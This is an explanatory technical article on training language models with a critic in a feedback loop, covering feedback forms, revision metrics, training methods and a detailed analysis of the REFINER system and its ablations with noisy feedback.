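# Training a language model in a feedback loop with a critic

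## What a generator, a critic and a feedback loop are

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine which token comes next. In a feedback loop with a critic, a language model called the generator drafts an answer to a question. The critic then explains in words what is wrong with the draft, and the generator revises it. The critic may be another language model, a person, or a program that holds the correct answer. Other names for the generator in papers are the actor, the policy and the solver.

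Developers can run the loop during training or at test time, when someone is using the finished model. At test time, a comment can improve the current answer, but the weights don't change, so the same mistake can come back on the next question. During training, the comment contributes to a change in the weights, which affects every later answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts methods largely by when they run the loop. Some systems run it at both times, including *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023), a complete example of training with a critic. In such systems, it is not obvious whether training or test-time use produced the benefit.

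### One round of the loop

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 8 pens and sells 5 pens, and the generator must work out how many are left. It drafts "3 + 8 = 11, 11 − 5 = 6". The critic receives the question and the draft and returns "The operator in step 1 is incorrect." The surrounding program joins the question, the draft and the comment into a new prompt, which the generator uses to write "3 × 8 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19".

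Only the prompt changed between the draft and the revision. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) write this step as x₁ = f(x₀, y₀, c₀), where x₀ is the question, y₀ the draft, c₀ the comment and x₁ the new prompt. The function f can be as simple as pasting the three together. The loop can repeat until the critic finds nothing wrong, a checker recognises the right answer, or the limit on attempts is reached.

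A round can fail because of either the critic or the generator. The critic might have blamed the subtraction, which was fine, or it might have been right and the generator might have ignored it. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to five attempts at coding problems, with feedback after each failure, and found that 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions repeated the previous attempt exactly, while Sonnet 4.6 never did this. The benefit of a loop therefore depends on the particular pair of generator and critic.

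### What the feedback can contain

The comment about the operator is one of several kinds of feedback the critic could have returned. The table shows the main kinds for the same wrong draft, ordered from least to most informative.

| Form | Feedback on the draft "3 + 8 = 11, 11 − 5 = 6" | What the generator can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct/incorrect bit | Incorrect. | Something has to change |
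| Score | 0.5 | Roughly how good the draft is, and whether it beats another draft |
| Structured feedback | Type: wrong operator. Position: step 1. Hint: equal groups. | The kind of error and its place |
| Free text | Each box holds 8 pens, so adding 3 and 8 does not count pens. | The reason for the error, and possibly a way to fix it |
| Full solution | 3 × 8 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19. | The whole answer, ready to copy |

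The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) notes that the simpler forms of feedback are easier to collect and train on but leave out information. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) similarly objects that training pipelines often have a model reason in words about an answer, then keep only the final number. Full solutions contain more information, but somebody has to write them. Song and colleagues favour text feedback because it is easier to obtain than a solution and more informative than a score.

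Structured feedback has fixed parts. In REFINER, these are an error type, an optional position and an optional hint, which a template turns into a sentence. *CriticGen* (2026) uses a score, a reason, a suggestion and a rewritten answer, in that order, so structured feedback can include a solution. The critic's prompt in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) allows one or two suggestions in a set format, to keep critiques consistent and training stable.

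*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a counting argument for how much the extra information should matter. Suppose a solution has L steps and each step has S options. A generator that is told only "incorrect" may, in the worst case, have to try on the order of S^L solutions. If the critic also points to the first wrong step, the generator can fix one step at a time, which takes about S × L tries. If the critic supplies the correction as well, it takes about L tries. With 5 steps and 10 options each, the three totals are 100,000, 50 and 5. The argument assumes a critic that never misplaces the error, and real generators do not guess blindly. The numbers therefore illustrate that more detailed feedback should reduce the number of tries, but they are not precise predictions.

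Their experiment also supports this. They took a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and picked out the 29% of training questions on which all four of its attempts failed. When told only that its solution was incorrect, the model produced a valid revision for 7.05% of these questions. Adding the correct final answer did not help (6.88%), perhaps because the model could not tell from the answer which step had failed. With a step-by-step critique, the rate rose to 55.37%, although only about 60% of the critiques were themselves valid.

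On a benchmark of specialised knowledge, however, Yen and colleagues found that written critiques helped only when they supplied knowledge the generator lacked. They counted how many of the requirements missed in a first attempt were met in a later one. Fresh attempts with no feedback fixed 36.5% of them, and a bare "failed" fixed 34.4%. Critiques from a model that had not seen the grading criteria fixed 36.8%, no measurable improvement over fresh attempts, while critiques from a model that had seen the criteria fixed 73.8%. On coding problems, by contrast, Sonnet 4.6 could often work out for itself why its program had failed, and a bare "failed" raised its success within five attempts by 17 to 26 points over five independent tries.

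An oracle critic is the extreme case of a knowledgeable critic. It compares the output with the known correct answer. In one setting of *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026), a model receives its own failed attempt and the letter of the correct multiple-choice option, and has to work out where its reasoning went wrong. An oracle critic is easy to set up for training data, which usually comes with answers, but impossible for a question whose answer nobody knows yet.

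### Four ways to train with a critic

The phrase "trained jointly with a critic" covers four arrangements, and a result from one need not hold in another.

In the most common reading, only the generator learns. The critic is then either an oracle or a frozen critic, a model whose weights stay fixed. REFINER and Critique-GRPO both work this way.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead holds the generator fixed and trains the critic, so only the advice the generator receives improves. The critic earns a reward when it judges the draft correctly and when the generator's revision is correct.

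In co-training, both the generator and the critic learn. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training the two. The critic writes several critiques of the same draft, the generator revises the draft once under each, and a judge (a model that gives scores rather than advice) rates the results. The critic's weights then shift towards the critiques that worked best, and the generator's weights shift towards the revisions that improved on their drafts. The critic keeps learning because the generator's mistakes change as it learns, so advice that suited it at the start may be useless later.

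Finally, one set of weights can serve as both generator and critic. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) let a model answer, tell it that there might be an error, and have it rewrite the solution. Any criticism happens within the second answer. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trains a single model on a mixture of solving problems and judging solutions. The mixture beat ordinary reinforcement learning, which in turn beat training on judging alone. Sharing weights can also hurt performance. In *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026), one model that switched roles by prompt improved less at generation than a generator and critic with separate updates. On training data, its final critiques were also slightly less accurate than its initial judgements (62.9% against 66.0%).

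### Measuring what a revision does

Four quantities describe a round of revision. First-attempt accuracy is the share of problems the generator gets right before any feedback, and revised accuracy is the share it gets right afterwards. The repair rate is the share of all problems that go from wrong to right, and the damage rate is the share of all problems that go from right to wrong. Only these two kinds of change affect the total, so

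revised accuracy = first-attempt accuracy + repair rate − damage rate.

If a generator gets 60 of 100 problems right at first, and revision corrects 12 wrong answers but makes 5 right ones wrong, then 67 are right at the end.

Revision can spoil more answers than it fixes. Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, before training it to correct itself, to reconsider its answers to competition mathematics problems. It corrected 4.6% of the answers but changed 15.8% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their answers without outside feedback, and accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

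Papers use different denominators for the rate at which a model damages right answers. Zhang reports that Llama-3.1-8B first got 230 of 1,319 school arithmetic problems right, then corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong. Those 44 are 3.3% of all the problems but 19.1% of the answers that were right at first, which is the denominator *S²R* (2025) uses. Rates from two papers can be compared only if they use the same denominator.

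The second kind of rate is still useful because it shows how the same behaviour affects generators with different starting accuracies. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) writes revised accuracy as a weighted sum of two abilities, keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones, with weights that depend on how many answers were right at the start. In the invented example, revision fixed 30% of the wrong answers (12 of 40) and broke about 8% of the right ones (5 of 60). At the same rates, a generator that starts with 90 of 100 answers right would gain 3, lose 7 or 8, and end near 85.5%. Revision at these rates raises accuracy if the generator starts below about 78% and lowers it if the generator starts above that.

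Two features of an experiment can make the loop look more effective than it is. First, the checker may end the loop as soon as an answer is right, as in the protocol of Yen and colleagues. Right answers are then never revised, so the damage rate must be zero. A revision can still break part of an answer that has not yet passed as a whole, and in their data many revisions failed this way after addressing every point in the feedback. Second, the loop gives the generator an extra attempt, which will sometimes succeed by luck. A fair test therefore compares the revision with a second independent try, not just with the first attempt.

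### Using feedback and internalising it

Training with a critic can teach a generator to use feedback, so that it revises better when it receives a comment. It can also teach the generator to internalise the comments it saw in training, so that its first attempts improve and it no longer needs comments at test time.

Suppose the generator that went from 60% to 67% is trained in two separate runs. After the first run, it scores 60% initially and 80% after feedback. After the second, it scores 75% initially and 77% after feedback. The first run would look better in a paper that reported only accuracy after feedback, but a user without a critic would get 60% accuracy from that model and 75% from the other. In practice, Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over several rounds improved second attempts but left first attempts nearly unchanged. A model that benefits from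 more attempts also doesn't necessarily make good use of feedback. Across 26 pairs of model and benchmark, Yen and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how much a model gained from extra independent attempts and how much it gained from extra attempts with feedback.

### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a prompt and a target text and adjusts the weights so that each token of the target becomes more likely. For a critic, the target is a good comment. For a generator, it may be a correct solution, or a correct revision that follows a wrong draft and a comment on it.

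Policy-gradient reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model writes its own answers, a checker or judge gives each a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded answers more probable. The method needs a baseline to decide what counts as well rewarded. Older algorithms use a value function, a second network that predicts the reward. Confusingly, reinforcement learning calls this network a critic as well, though it outputs numbers and gives no advice. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives an advantage:

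advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

If one of four attempts at the pens problem is right, with reward 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the right one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO saves memory by dropping the value function, but it usually needs many more samples per question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. When all the answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. In that case, Zhang and colleagues have the generator revise its drafts using the critic's critiques, and they add some of the revisions to the group.

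Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. A feedback loop produces suitable pairs as a by-product, because when a revision improves on its draft, the revision can serve as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one. Kim and colleagues train their generator on such pairs and their critic with GRPO.

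Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually a larger model, but in a feedback loop it can be the generator itself with a comment in its prompt. In that case, training makes the revision "3 × 8 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19" more probable when the prompt contains only the question about the pens, without the wrong draft or the comment.

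## REFINER, a complete example of training with a critic

Paul and colleagues posted REFINER online in 2023 and presented it in March 2024 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. It was an early design that covered the whole process: generating feedback data, training a critic on it, training a generator to revise its work using feedback, and running the two together on new problems. Because the generator and the critic are separate models, an experimenter can remove the critic during the generator's training or when solving new problems, and see what changes.

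REFINER's scores are out of date, but its design and the comparisons between versions of it are still useful. The two generators that Paul and colleagues trained have 220 million and 770 million parameters, and training on a single graphics processor took 8 hours for the critic and 12 for the generator. Their best result on SVAMP, a test of primary-school arithmetic, was 70.6% of answers correct, with the much larger GPT-3.5 as generator. By January 2025, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o1 made no errors on 273 SVAMP problems at its high reasoning setting, and that no model in the comparison made more than 13. Vendrow and colleagues had started with 300 problems, removed 27 badly written ones and corrected the answers to three others, so REFINER's scores on the original test also contain some noise.

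### Splitting a problem into a step and an answer

REFINER treats reasoning as two predictions. Given a problem x, the generator first writes an intermediate step z, and then an answer y that may depend on it:

p(y|x) = p(y|x,z) p(z|x)

The first factor is the probability of giving the answer y once the step z has been written, and the second is the probability of writing z for this problem. The product accounts for only one z, while the full probability of y would sum this product over every possible z. The formula reflects the design's assumption that feedback that improves z should also improve y.

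Paul and colleagues chose three tasks in which z takes different forms. In math word problems, x is a short story with a question, z is an equation and y is the number that the equation gives. In synthetic logic, x is a fact and five made-up rules, z is the chain of inferences drawn from them, and y is the conclusion. In moral stories, x describes a situation, a person's intention and an immoral way of carrying it out. The generator states the moral norm that the immoral action breaks (z) and then suggests a moral action (y). In one story, Jim wants a classmate to know that the classmate's answer in class was wrong, so he laughs at him. A good norm is "It's hurtful to make fun of your classmates", and a good action is to tell the classmate the right answer and offer help after school.

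Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) introduced the arithmetic test, SVAMP, in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*. They found that models could solve up to 78% of the problems in an older collection, MAWPS, with the question deleted, apparently by matching familiar wording to familiar equations. SVAMP makes such matching harder by changing a story slightly so that a different equation applies. In one example, Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5. If Jack gives Mary 3 pens, he has 8 − 3 = 5 left, but if Mary gives him 3, he has 8 + 3 = 11.

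Paul and colleagues give MAWPS as the source of their 3,138 training problems, but Patel and colleagues count only 2,373 problems in it. The number 3,138 matches the size of the usual training set for SVAMP, which, according to *Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks* (2023), combines MAWPS with a second collection, ASDiv-A. SVAMP's test problems are variations on problems from ASDiv-A, so REFINER's generator had probably trained on problems closely resembling those in the test.

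The version in which Mary gives Jack 3 pens illustrates REFINER from beginning to end. In the equation-writing task, names replace the numbers in the story, so 8, 5 and 3 become number0, number1 and number2. The correct step is "number0 + number2". A program then puts the numbers back and calculates the result, so for the small generators a correct equation guarantees a correct answer.

### Making feedback by breaking correct steps

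A critic needs many examples of wrong steps, each with an accurate description of the mistake. Paul and colleagues avoided paying people to write them by starting from the correct steps in the training data and damaging them in known ways. Whoever replaces a plus sign with a minus sign also knows what the feedback should be. They first listed the kinds of error that each task allows, with a template for each:

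| Task | Type of error | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | Incorrect number | The [first, second…] number in [equation] is incorrect. |
| | Incorrect operator | The operator in [equation] is incorrect. |
| | Missing operator | An operator is missing. |
| Synthetic logic | Logically invalid | The [name] operator makes inference rule [number] invalid. |
| | Missing link | Missing link between the fact and the rules. |
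| | Missing implicit knowledge | The implicit knowledge is missing. |
| Moral stories | Contradiction | Contradiction. |
| | Semantic misalignment | Semantically misaligned: [piece of text] |

For arithmetic and logic, simple rules alter the correct step by omitting, replacing or adding parts. In the problem about Jack's pens, a rule changes "number0 + number2" to "number0 − number2" and records the error type and the equation's number, #0. The template turns this record into "The operator in #0 is incorrect." In a logic problem, deleting one or more inferences from the chain produces a "missing link" example.

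Most moral norms combine a judgement with an action, and either can be changed to create an error, since there are no operators to swap. Reversing the judgement creates a contradiction, such as "You should make fun of your classmates." Replacing the action with another phrase from the story creates a misalignment, such as "It's good to know the answer", which is harmless but unrelated to laughing at someone. Paul and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5 to write wrong steps of a requested type and collected 20,000 to 30,000 of them per task.

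The critic, a 220-million-parameter model, then learns by supervised fine-tuning. Its input is the problem x with a step u, which may be the correct step z or a damaged one z′, and its target is the matching feedback f(u). Training minimises

L(β) = −log p_β(f(u) | x, u)

where β stands for the critic's weights. For "number0 − number2" the target is the sentence about the operator. For "number0 + number2" it is "No", meaning that there is nothing to correct, and without such examples the critic would learn to find fault with everything. The input never includes the correct step alongside a wrong one, so the critic must learn to recognise the mistake from the problem alone. That is what allows it to work on new problems. Paul and colleagues rejected automatic similarity scores as a substitute partly because these need the correct step for comparison, and at test time nobody has it.

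### Training the generator

Paul and colleagues first warm up the generator by fine-tuning it on 10% of the training data, with problems as input and correct steps as targets. Without this warm-up, its first drafts would be close to random, and comments on them would teach it little about the mistakes it will actually make.

After the warm-up, the generator writes several drafts for each problem using nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 0.5. The drafts vary but rarely contain very unlikely tokens. The critic then comments on one draft picked at random. Picking at random instead of taking the best draft exposes the generator to a wider range of feedback.

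Suppose the chosen draft for Jack's pens is "number0 − number2". The generator now receives the story, this draft and "The operator in #0 is incorrect", and the update makes the correct equation more probable as its next output. Over up to T rounds, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(z | x, z′ₜ, fₜ)

where θ stands for the generator's weights, z for the correct step, z′ₜ for the draft in round t and fₜ for the feedback on it. If the generator gives "number0 + number2" a probability of 0.2 after reading the feedback, this round contributes −log 0.2, or about 1.61. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, it contributes 0.69. Paul and colleagues used three rounds.

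This is supervised fine-tuning with an unusual input, not reinforcement learning. There is no reward, and the target is the correct equation whatever the draft contained. The generator learns to use feedback such as "the operator is incorrect" only to the extent that it helps predict the correct equation better than the story alone would. In this case, the comment rules out subtraction, and the generator has to use the story to choose among the other three operators.

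In the pseudocode, each problem's first round also has no earlier draft, and its feedback is set to "No". That round trains the generator to produce the correct step directly from the problem, as in ordinary training. REFINER therefore trains first attempts and revisions together.

### The critic in training is not the critic at test time

Paul and colleagues state that an oracle critic supplies the feedback during generator training, and that the trained critic is used only at inference. Accordingly, the critic in the pseudocode receives the problem and the draft in both stages, but receives the correct step only in training. The paper is easy to misread on this point because the introduction describes a critic that gives feedback in both stages, and the pseudocode uses the same symbol for the critic in both.

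For Jack's pens, the oracle critic can compare "number0 − number2" with the correct equation, "number0 + number2", detect that the operators differ and fill in the template. The trained critic has to infer from the story that subtraction is wrong.

The two models are thus never updated together, and the trained critic's feedback does not affect the generator's weights. A better trained critic would raise the test score without changing the generator. The generator is also trained with feedback that is always right, but then has to work with a critic that makes mistakes. Paul and colleagues examined this mismatch by adding noise to the feedback.

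The public code leaves some doubt about the details. In Paul and colleagues' README, the command for training REFINER also loads a saved critic model, which the paper's account would not require. But the README gives a separate command for training the critic, so it does not describe co-training either.

### Running the loop on a new problem

At test time the generator writes its single most likely step instead of sampling several. The trained critic reads the problem and the step. If it returns "No hint", the step is final. Otherwise the generator revises the step, up to a set number of rounds.

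With the trained critic, Paul and colleagues allowed only one round of feedback. If the generator writes "number0 − number2" and the critic objects to the operator, the generator might then write "number0 + number2", from which the program calculates 11. If it writes "number0 × number2" instead, it cannot revise again.

In a manual check of 100 arithmetic problems, Paul and colleagues found cases in which the critic was right but the generator still wrote a wrong equation, sometimes because the feedback was ambiguous. In other cases the feedback was incomplete, particularly when an equation contained several mistakes, and the generator fixed only part of the equation.

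### What the main comparisons found

The table gives the main results as percentages. In the GPT-3.5 rows, the model received feedback from the trained critic but no training of its own. Paul and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5, one for text and one for code, and these rows show results for the text version.

| Task and measure | Generator | Baseline | With REFINER |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, correct equations | 220M parameters | 34.1 | 47.2 |
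| SVAMP, correct equations | 770M parameters | 46.7 | 53.8 |
| SVAMP, correct equations | GPT-3.5 | 64.1 | 67.3 |
| SVAMP, correct answers | GPT-3.5 | 67.1 | 70.6 |
| Synthetic logic, correct steps | 220M parameters | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| Synthetic logic, correct conclusions | 220M parameters | 94.1 | 97.3 |
| Synthetic logic, correct steps | GPT-3.5 | 14.3 | 21.1 |
| Synthetic logic, correct conclusions | GPT-3.5 | 40.6 | 42.1 |
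| Moral stories, relevant norms | 770M parameters | 49 | 69 |
| Moral stories, relevant actions | 770M parameters | 58 | 73 |

The smallest generator gained the most on equations, 13.1 points. REFINER uses two models where the baseline uses one, so the small system has 440 million parameters in total. It still slightly outscored the 770-million-parameter baseline (47.2% against 46.7%), which suggests that adding a second small model used parameters at least as well as enlarging the generator. The gain combines better first attempts with the effect of feedback on the current problem. Paul and colleagues separated the two by removing the critic at test time.

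With an oracle critic at test time, the two trained generators reached 66.0% and 68.1%. The oracle gave three rounds of feedback and the trained critic gave one, so some of the improvement over the trained critic comes from the extra attempts. The oracle also had the correct equation, so these figures are only an upper bound.

The GPT-3.5 result isolates the effect of the trained critic, because GPT-3.5's weights never changed. The critic was about one eight-hundredth of GPT-3.5's reported size and was trained on artificially damaged equations, but its feedback raised GPT-3.5's equation accuracy by about 3 points. Paul and colleagues add that a person can replace the critic at test time.

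For a random sample of 100 moral stories, three paid annotators judged whether each norm and action was relevant. The 20-point gain in relevant norms is large compared with the standard error, which is around 7 points for a sample of this size. But the annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was only 0.33 to 0.38 for norms. The result is good evidence that REFINER's norms fitted the stories better, but it gives only a rough idea of how much better.

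Paul and colleagues also compared REFINER with Self-Correct, an earlier method in which a second model learns to improve the generator's draft instead of commenting on its steps. On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school arithmetic problems, a 1.3-billion-parameter generator scored 8.5% alone, 21.2% with Self-Correct and 23.4% with REFINER, so most of the improvement did not require a critic's comments.

### A reinforcement-learning baseline with the wrong reward

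The paper also reports that REFINER beat a reinforcement learning baseline that used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm with a value function. On SVAMP equations, PPO lowered the small generator's score from 34.1% to 31.5% and raised the large one's from 46.7% to 48.2%, both well below REFINER's scores. Paul and colleagues conclude that structured text feedback can be more useful than a numerical reward.

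Their reward, however, was BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many words and short word sequences a text shares with a reference. BLEU is a poor guide to whether an equation is right, so a generator trained on it can receive substantial reward for equations that resemble the correct one but give the wrong number. The wrong equation for Jack's pens, "number0 − number2", shares two of its three tokens with the correct one. The equation "number2 + number0" gives the right answer but loses credit because its tokens are in a different order.

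PPO's poor results are therefore little evidence of how well it would work with a reward for correctness, which would give 1 for an equation that produces 11 and 0 for one that produces 5. That reward would have been easy to compute here, since a program already executed the equations. Paul and colleagues limit their claim to values from automatic metrics, and note that optimising directly for human preferences might give different results.

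*Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) later trained small models with a reward for verified answers and also tested them on SVAMP. A 125-million-parameter model reached 40.1%, and a 350-million-parameter model reached 41.4%. Adding extra data and further rewards raised these scores to 44.3% and 46.6%. These scores fall between the small generator's baseline and its score with REFINER, but the models had different pretraining and training data, so the scores don't show which method is better. Comparing the methods directly would require training REFINER's generator on its original training problems, with a correctness reward in place of BLEU.

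### Better steps without better answers

REFINER's design assumes that better steps lead to better answers. In the arithmetic task with the small generators, this is true by construction, because a program calculates the answer from the equation. The synthetic logic task does test the assumption, because the model writes the conclusion itself.

The trained generator passed, with its steps improving by 2.9 points and its conclusions by 3.2. With GPT-3.5, the critic's feedback improved the steps by 6.8 points but the conclusions by only 1.5. The gap was wider with the code version of GPT-3.5, where the steps improved by 9.4 points and the conclusions by 1.6.

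GPT-3.5's scores before feedback suggest a reason. It got 14.3% of the steps right but 40.6% of the conclusions. Even if every correct step led to a correct conclusion, GPT-3.5 must have reached the correct conclusion after a wrong step in at least 26.3% of all problems. Correcting a step helps less when the model can reach the right conclusion anyway.

A little algebra puts a number on this. Let s be the share of correct steps, a the accuracy of conclusions after a correct step, and b their accuracy after a wrong one. Then

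accuracy of conclusions = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If feedback raises s without changing a or b, conclusions improve by the rise in s multiplied by (a − b). For GPT-3.5, this gives a − b = 1.5 ÷ 6.8, or about 0.22, so a correct step would have made a correct conclusion only 22 percentage points more likely. For the trained generator, the same calculation gives 1.1, which is impossible because a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Unless the excess is noise, the generator's a or b must have changed too. Such a change is plausible because the generator's weights had changed, while GPT-3.5's had not.

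Paul and colleagues infer that GPT-3.5's written steps may not be what produces its answers. The same totals could also result if the critic mostly repaired steps on problems where the conclusion was already right. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing, for each problem, whether the steps and the conclusion were right before and after feedback. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses labels of this kind for newer models. Its annotators judge the final answer and look for the earliest false step separately, so a solution can be labeled as having a right answer but an error in the reasoning.

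A more direct test is to change the steps and see whether the answer follows. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024), a later study with the same first author as REFINER, gave models a question together with reasoning written for a slightly different one. For example, a question about whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan came with reasoning that compared Poseidon with Neptune. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time. The dependence varied greatly by model and task. On school arithmetic, the substituted reasoning lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56.3 points but GPT-4's by only 21.0. A model that keeps to the right answer despite misleading steps is in one sense robust, but a critic that comments on those steps then has less influence over the answer.

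To fix this, they trained a separate small model for each factor in REFINER's formula. The model for p(z|x) learned to prefer correct reasoning to altered reasoning. The model for p(y|x,z) learned to give the answer its reasoning supports, even when the reasoning had been altered to support a wrong one. Accuracy on four question-answering tasks was 2 to 3 points higher than with standard fine-tuning. REFINER's critic comments only on z, so the link from z to y remains weak when the generator is untrained, as with GPT-3.5.

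The link between correct reasoning and correct answers is also weak in models that write long reasoning before they answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which statements in the reasoning fed into the final answer and found that 79.6% of the errors did not connect to it, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct. If a critic flagged every false step in these texts, most of its comments would be about mistakes that didn't affect the answer. In small fine-tuned models, too, correct answers often came with faulty reasoning. On one question-answering dataset in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), only 2.5% of outputs had both a correct answer and correct reasoning.

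Correct steps can be useful even when the answer does not change. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the examples of teaching, debugging and software agents that act on intermediate results, where one false step can do harm even if the final answer is right. A user who wants only the answer gains less, though, because GPT-3.5's 6.8-point improvement in logical steps came with a 1.5-point improvement in final answers.

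## Experiments that remove, corrupt or replace the feedback

REFINER's small generator gained 13.1 points on arithmetic equations. The gain could have come from the oracle critic's comments in training, the trained critic's comments at test time, or both, so Paul and colleagues removed the critic from one stage at a time. Later studies kept the generator's weights fixed and changed only the comment, which shows how much of the benefit comes from the comment's content rather than from having another try.

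### Removing the critic from REFINER

The table gives the small generator's accuracy on SVAMP equations under each arrangement.

| Critic in training | Critic at test time | Correct equations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.1 |
| None | Trained critic | Not tested |
| Oracle, without the sampling of several drafts | None | 37.4 |
| Oracle | None | 39.8 |
| Oracle | Trained critic, one round | 47.2 |
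| Oracle | Oracle, three rounds | 66.0 |

If the results are taken at face value, feedback during training improved REFINER's first attempts by 5.7 points, the trained critic's comments at test time added 7.4, and a perfect critic would have added another 18.8. The generator would then keep a little under half of its gain with the trained critic when run without one.

The comments may not account for all of the 5.7-point difference, however. The baseline generator, which scored 34.1%, had ordinary fine-tuning, while REFINER's generator also saw its own wrong drafts and had to predict each correct equation several times from different inputs. Paul and colleagues did train the baseline a fair amount, giving every model up to 20 passes through the data and ending training when the loss on held-out problems stopped improving. But the wrong drafts are extra training material, which might have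 helped even if every comment had been blank.

Part of the 5.7-point gain depends on sampling several drafts and commenting on a random one. Paul and colleagues credit this sampling with 3.3 points, but the difference in their table is 2.4 (39.8 − 37.4). The 3.3 points are the gain over the baseline from training with the critic but without the sampling. With SVAMP's 1,000 test problems, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 2.4-point difference is therefore weak evidence that the sampling helps, but the 5.7-point gain is fairly solid evidence that the whole training procedure beats ordinary fine-tuning.

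The 7.4 points measure how much a critic helps a generator that has already practised using comments. Testing whether that practice was necessary would require giving the critic's comments to the baseline generator, and the table has no such row. If the baseline couldn't use the comments, it would stay at about 34.1%, and the 7.4 points would depend entirely on the training. If it rose to 41.5%, the training would have improved first attempts without making the generator any better at using feedback. The nearest available result is for GPT-3.5, which gained 3.2 points from the same critic without that training. But GPT-3.5 is a far larger model, and its prompt included two examples of how to revise an equation after feedback.

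The final step, from 47.2% to 66.0%, combines better comments with two extra rounds. A rough calculation shows how much those rounds could matter. Without feedback, the generator gets 60.2% of the equations wrong, and after three rounds with the oracle it gets 34.0% wrong. If each round repaired the same fraction q of the remaining errors, then

60.2 × (1 − q)³ = 34.0

and q is about 0.17. A single round would have brought accuracy to 50.2%, only 3 points above the trained critic. In practice the easiest errors probably go first, so the oracle's one-round score was probably higher than that. The trained critic's real shortfall lies somewhere between 3 and 18.8 points, and only a one-round test of the oracle could say where.

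Paul and colleagues ran this stage-by-stage comparison only on arithmetic. On synthetic logic, the generator wrote 93.5% of the steps correctly with its trained critic, and the oracle raised this only to 96.2%. With half the training data, the baseline's score on logic fell to 84.3% and REFINER's to 88.3%, so REFINER's advantage grew from 2.9 points to 4.0.

### Wrong comments in training and at test time

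Paul and colleagues also corrupted the oracle's feedback by replacing some of its comments with random ones. At a noise level of 25%, for example, they replaced a quarter of the comments. They added noise during training in one experiment and at test time in another, and the results were very different.

With up to 50% noise in training, the generator's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a generator trained with the perfect oracle, although a loss of two or three points could go undetected with only 1,000 test problems. Above 75% noise, the generator scored the same whether it received comments from the oracle or the trained critic at test time. The oracle's comments are much better, so this suggests that the generator had learned to ignore comments.

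Noise at test time was much more damaging to a generator that had trained with the perfect oracle. At 25% noise, the random comments already made the generator do worse than it did with the trained critic. Above 50%, the comments significantly harmed the generator's performance.

The difference arises because the comment is only an input during training, so a wrong comment doesn't change the target, which is the correct equation. Suppose the draft for Jack's pens is "number0 − number2" and a random comment marks the first number as wrong. The update still makes "number0 + number2" more probable, and over many such examples the generator learns how far it can rely on comments. At test time the weights are fixed, so the generator relies on comments as much as it did in training. If it trained with a perfect oracle, a complaint always meant a wrong draft, and the generator never had to keep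 a correct equation despite a false complaint.

Suppose, for illustration, that a random comment is equally likely to be "No" or any of the three arithmetic complaints. At 25% noise, about 19% of correct drafts (0.25 × 0.75) would receive a false complaint. Since the generator gets 39.8% of equations right at first, this would affect about 7.5% of all problems. If the generator changed every one of these correct equations, the loss would roughly equal the 7.4 points that the trained critic added.

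The trained critic also makes mistakes, but many of them are less harmful than a random comment. For instance, it may mention only one of two errors in an equation, and the generator can still fix that one. The noise test therefore does not imply that the trained critic is right more than 75% of the time.

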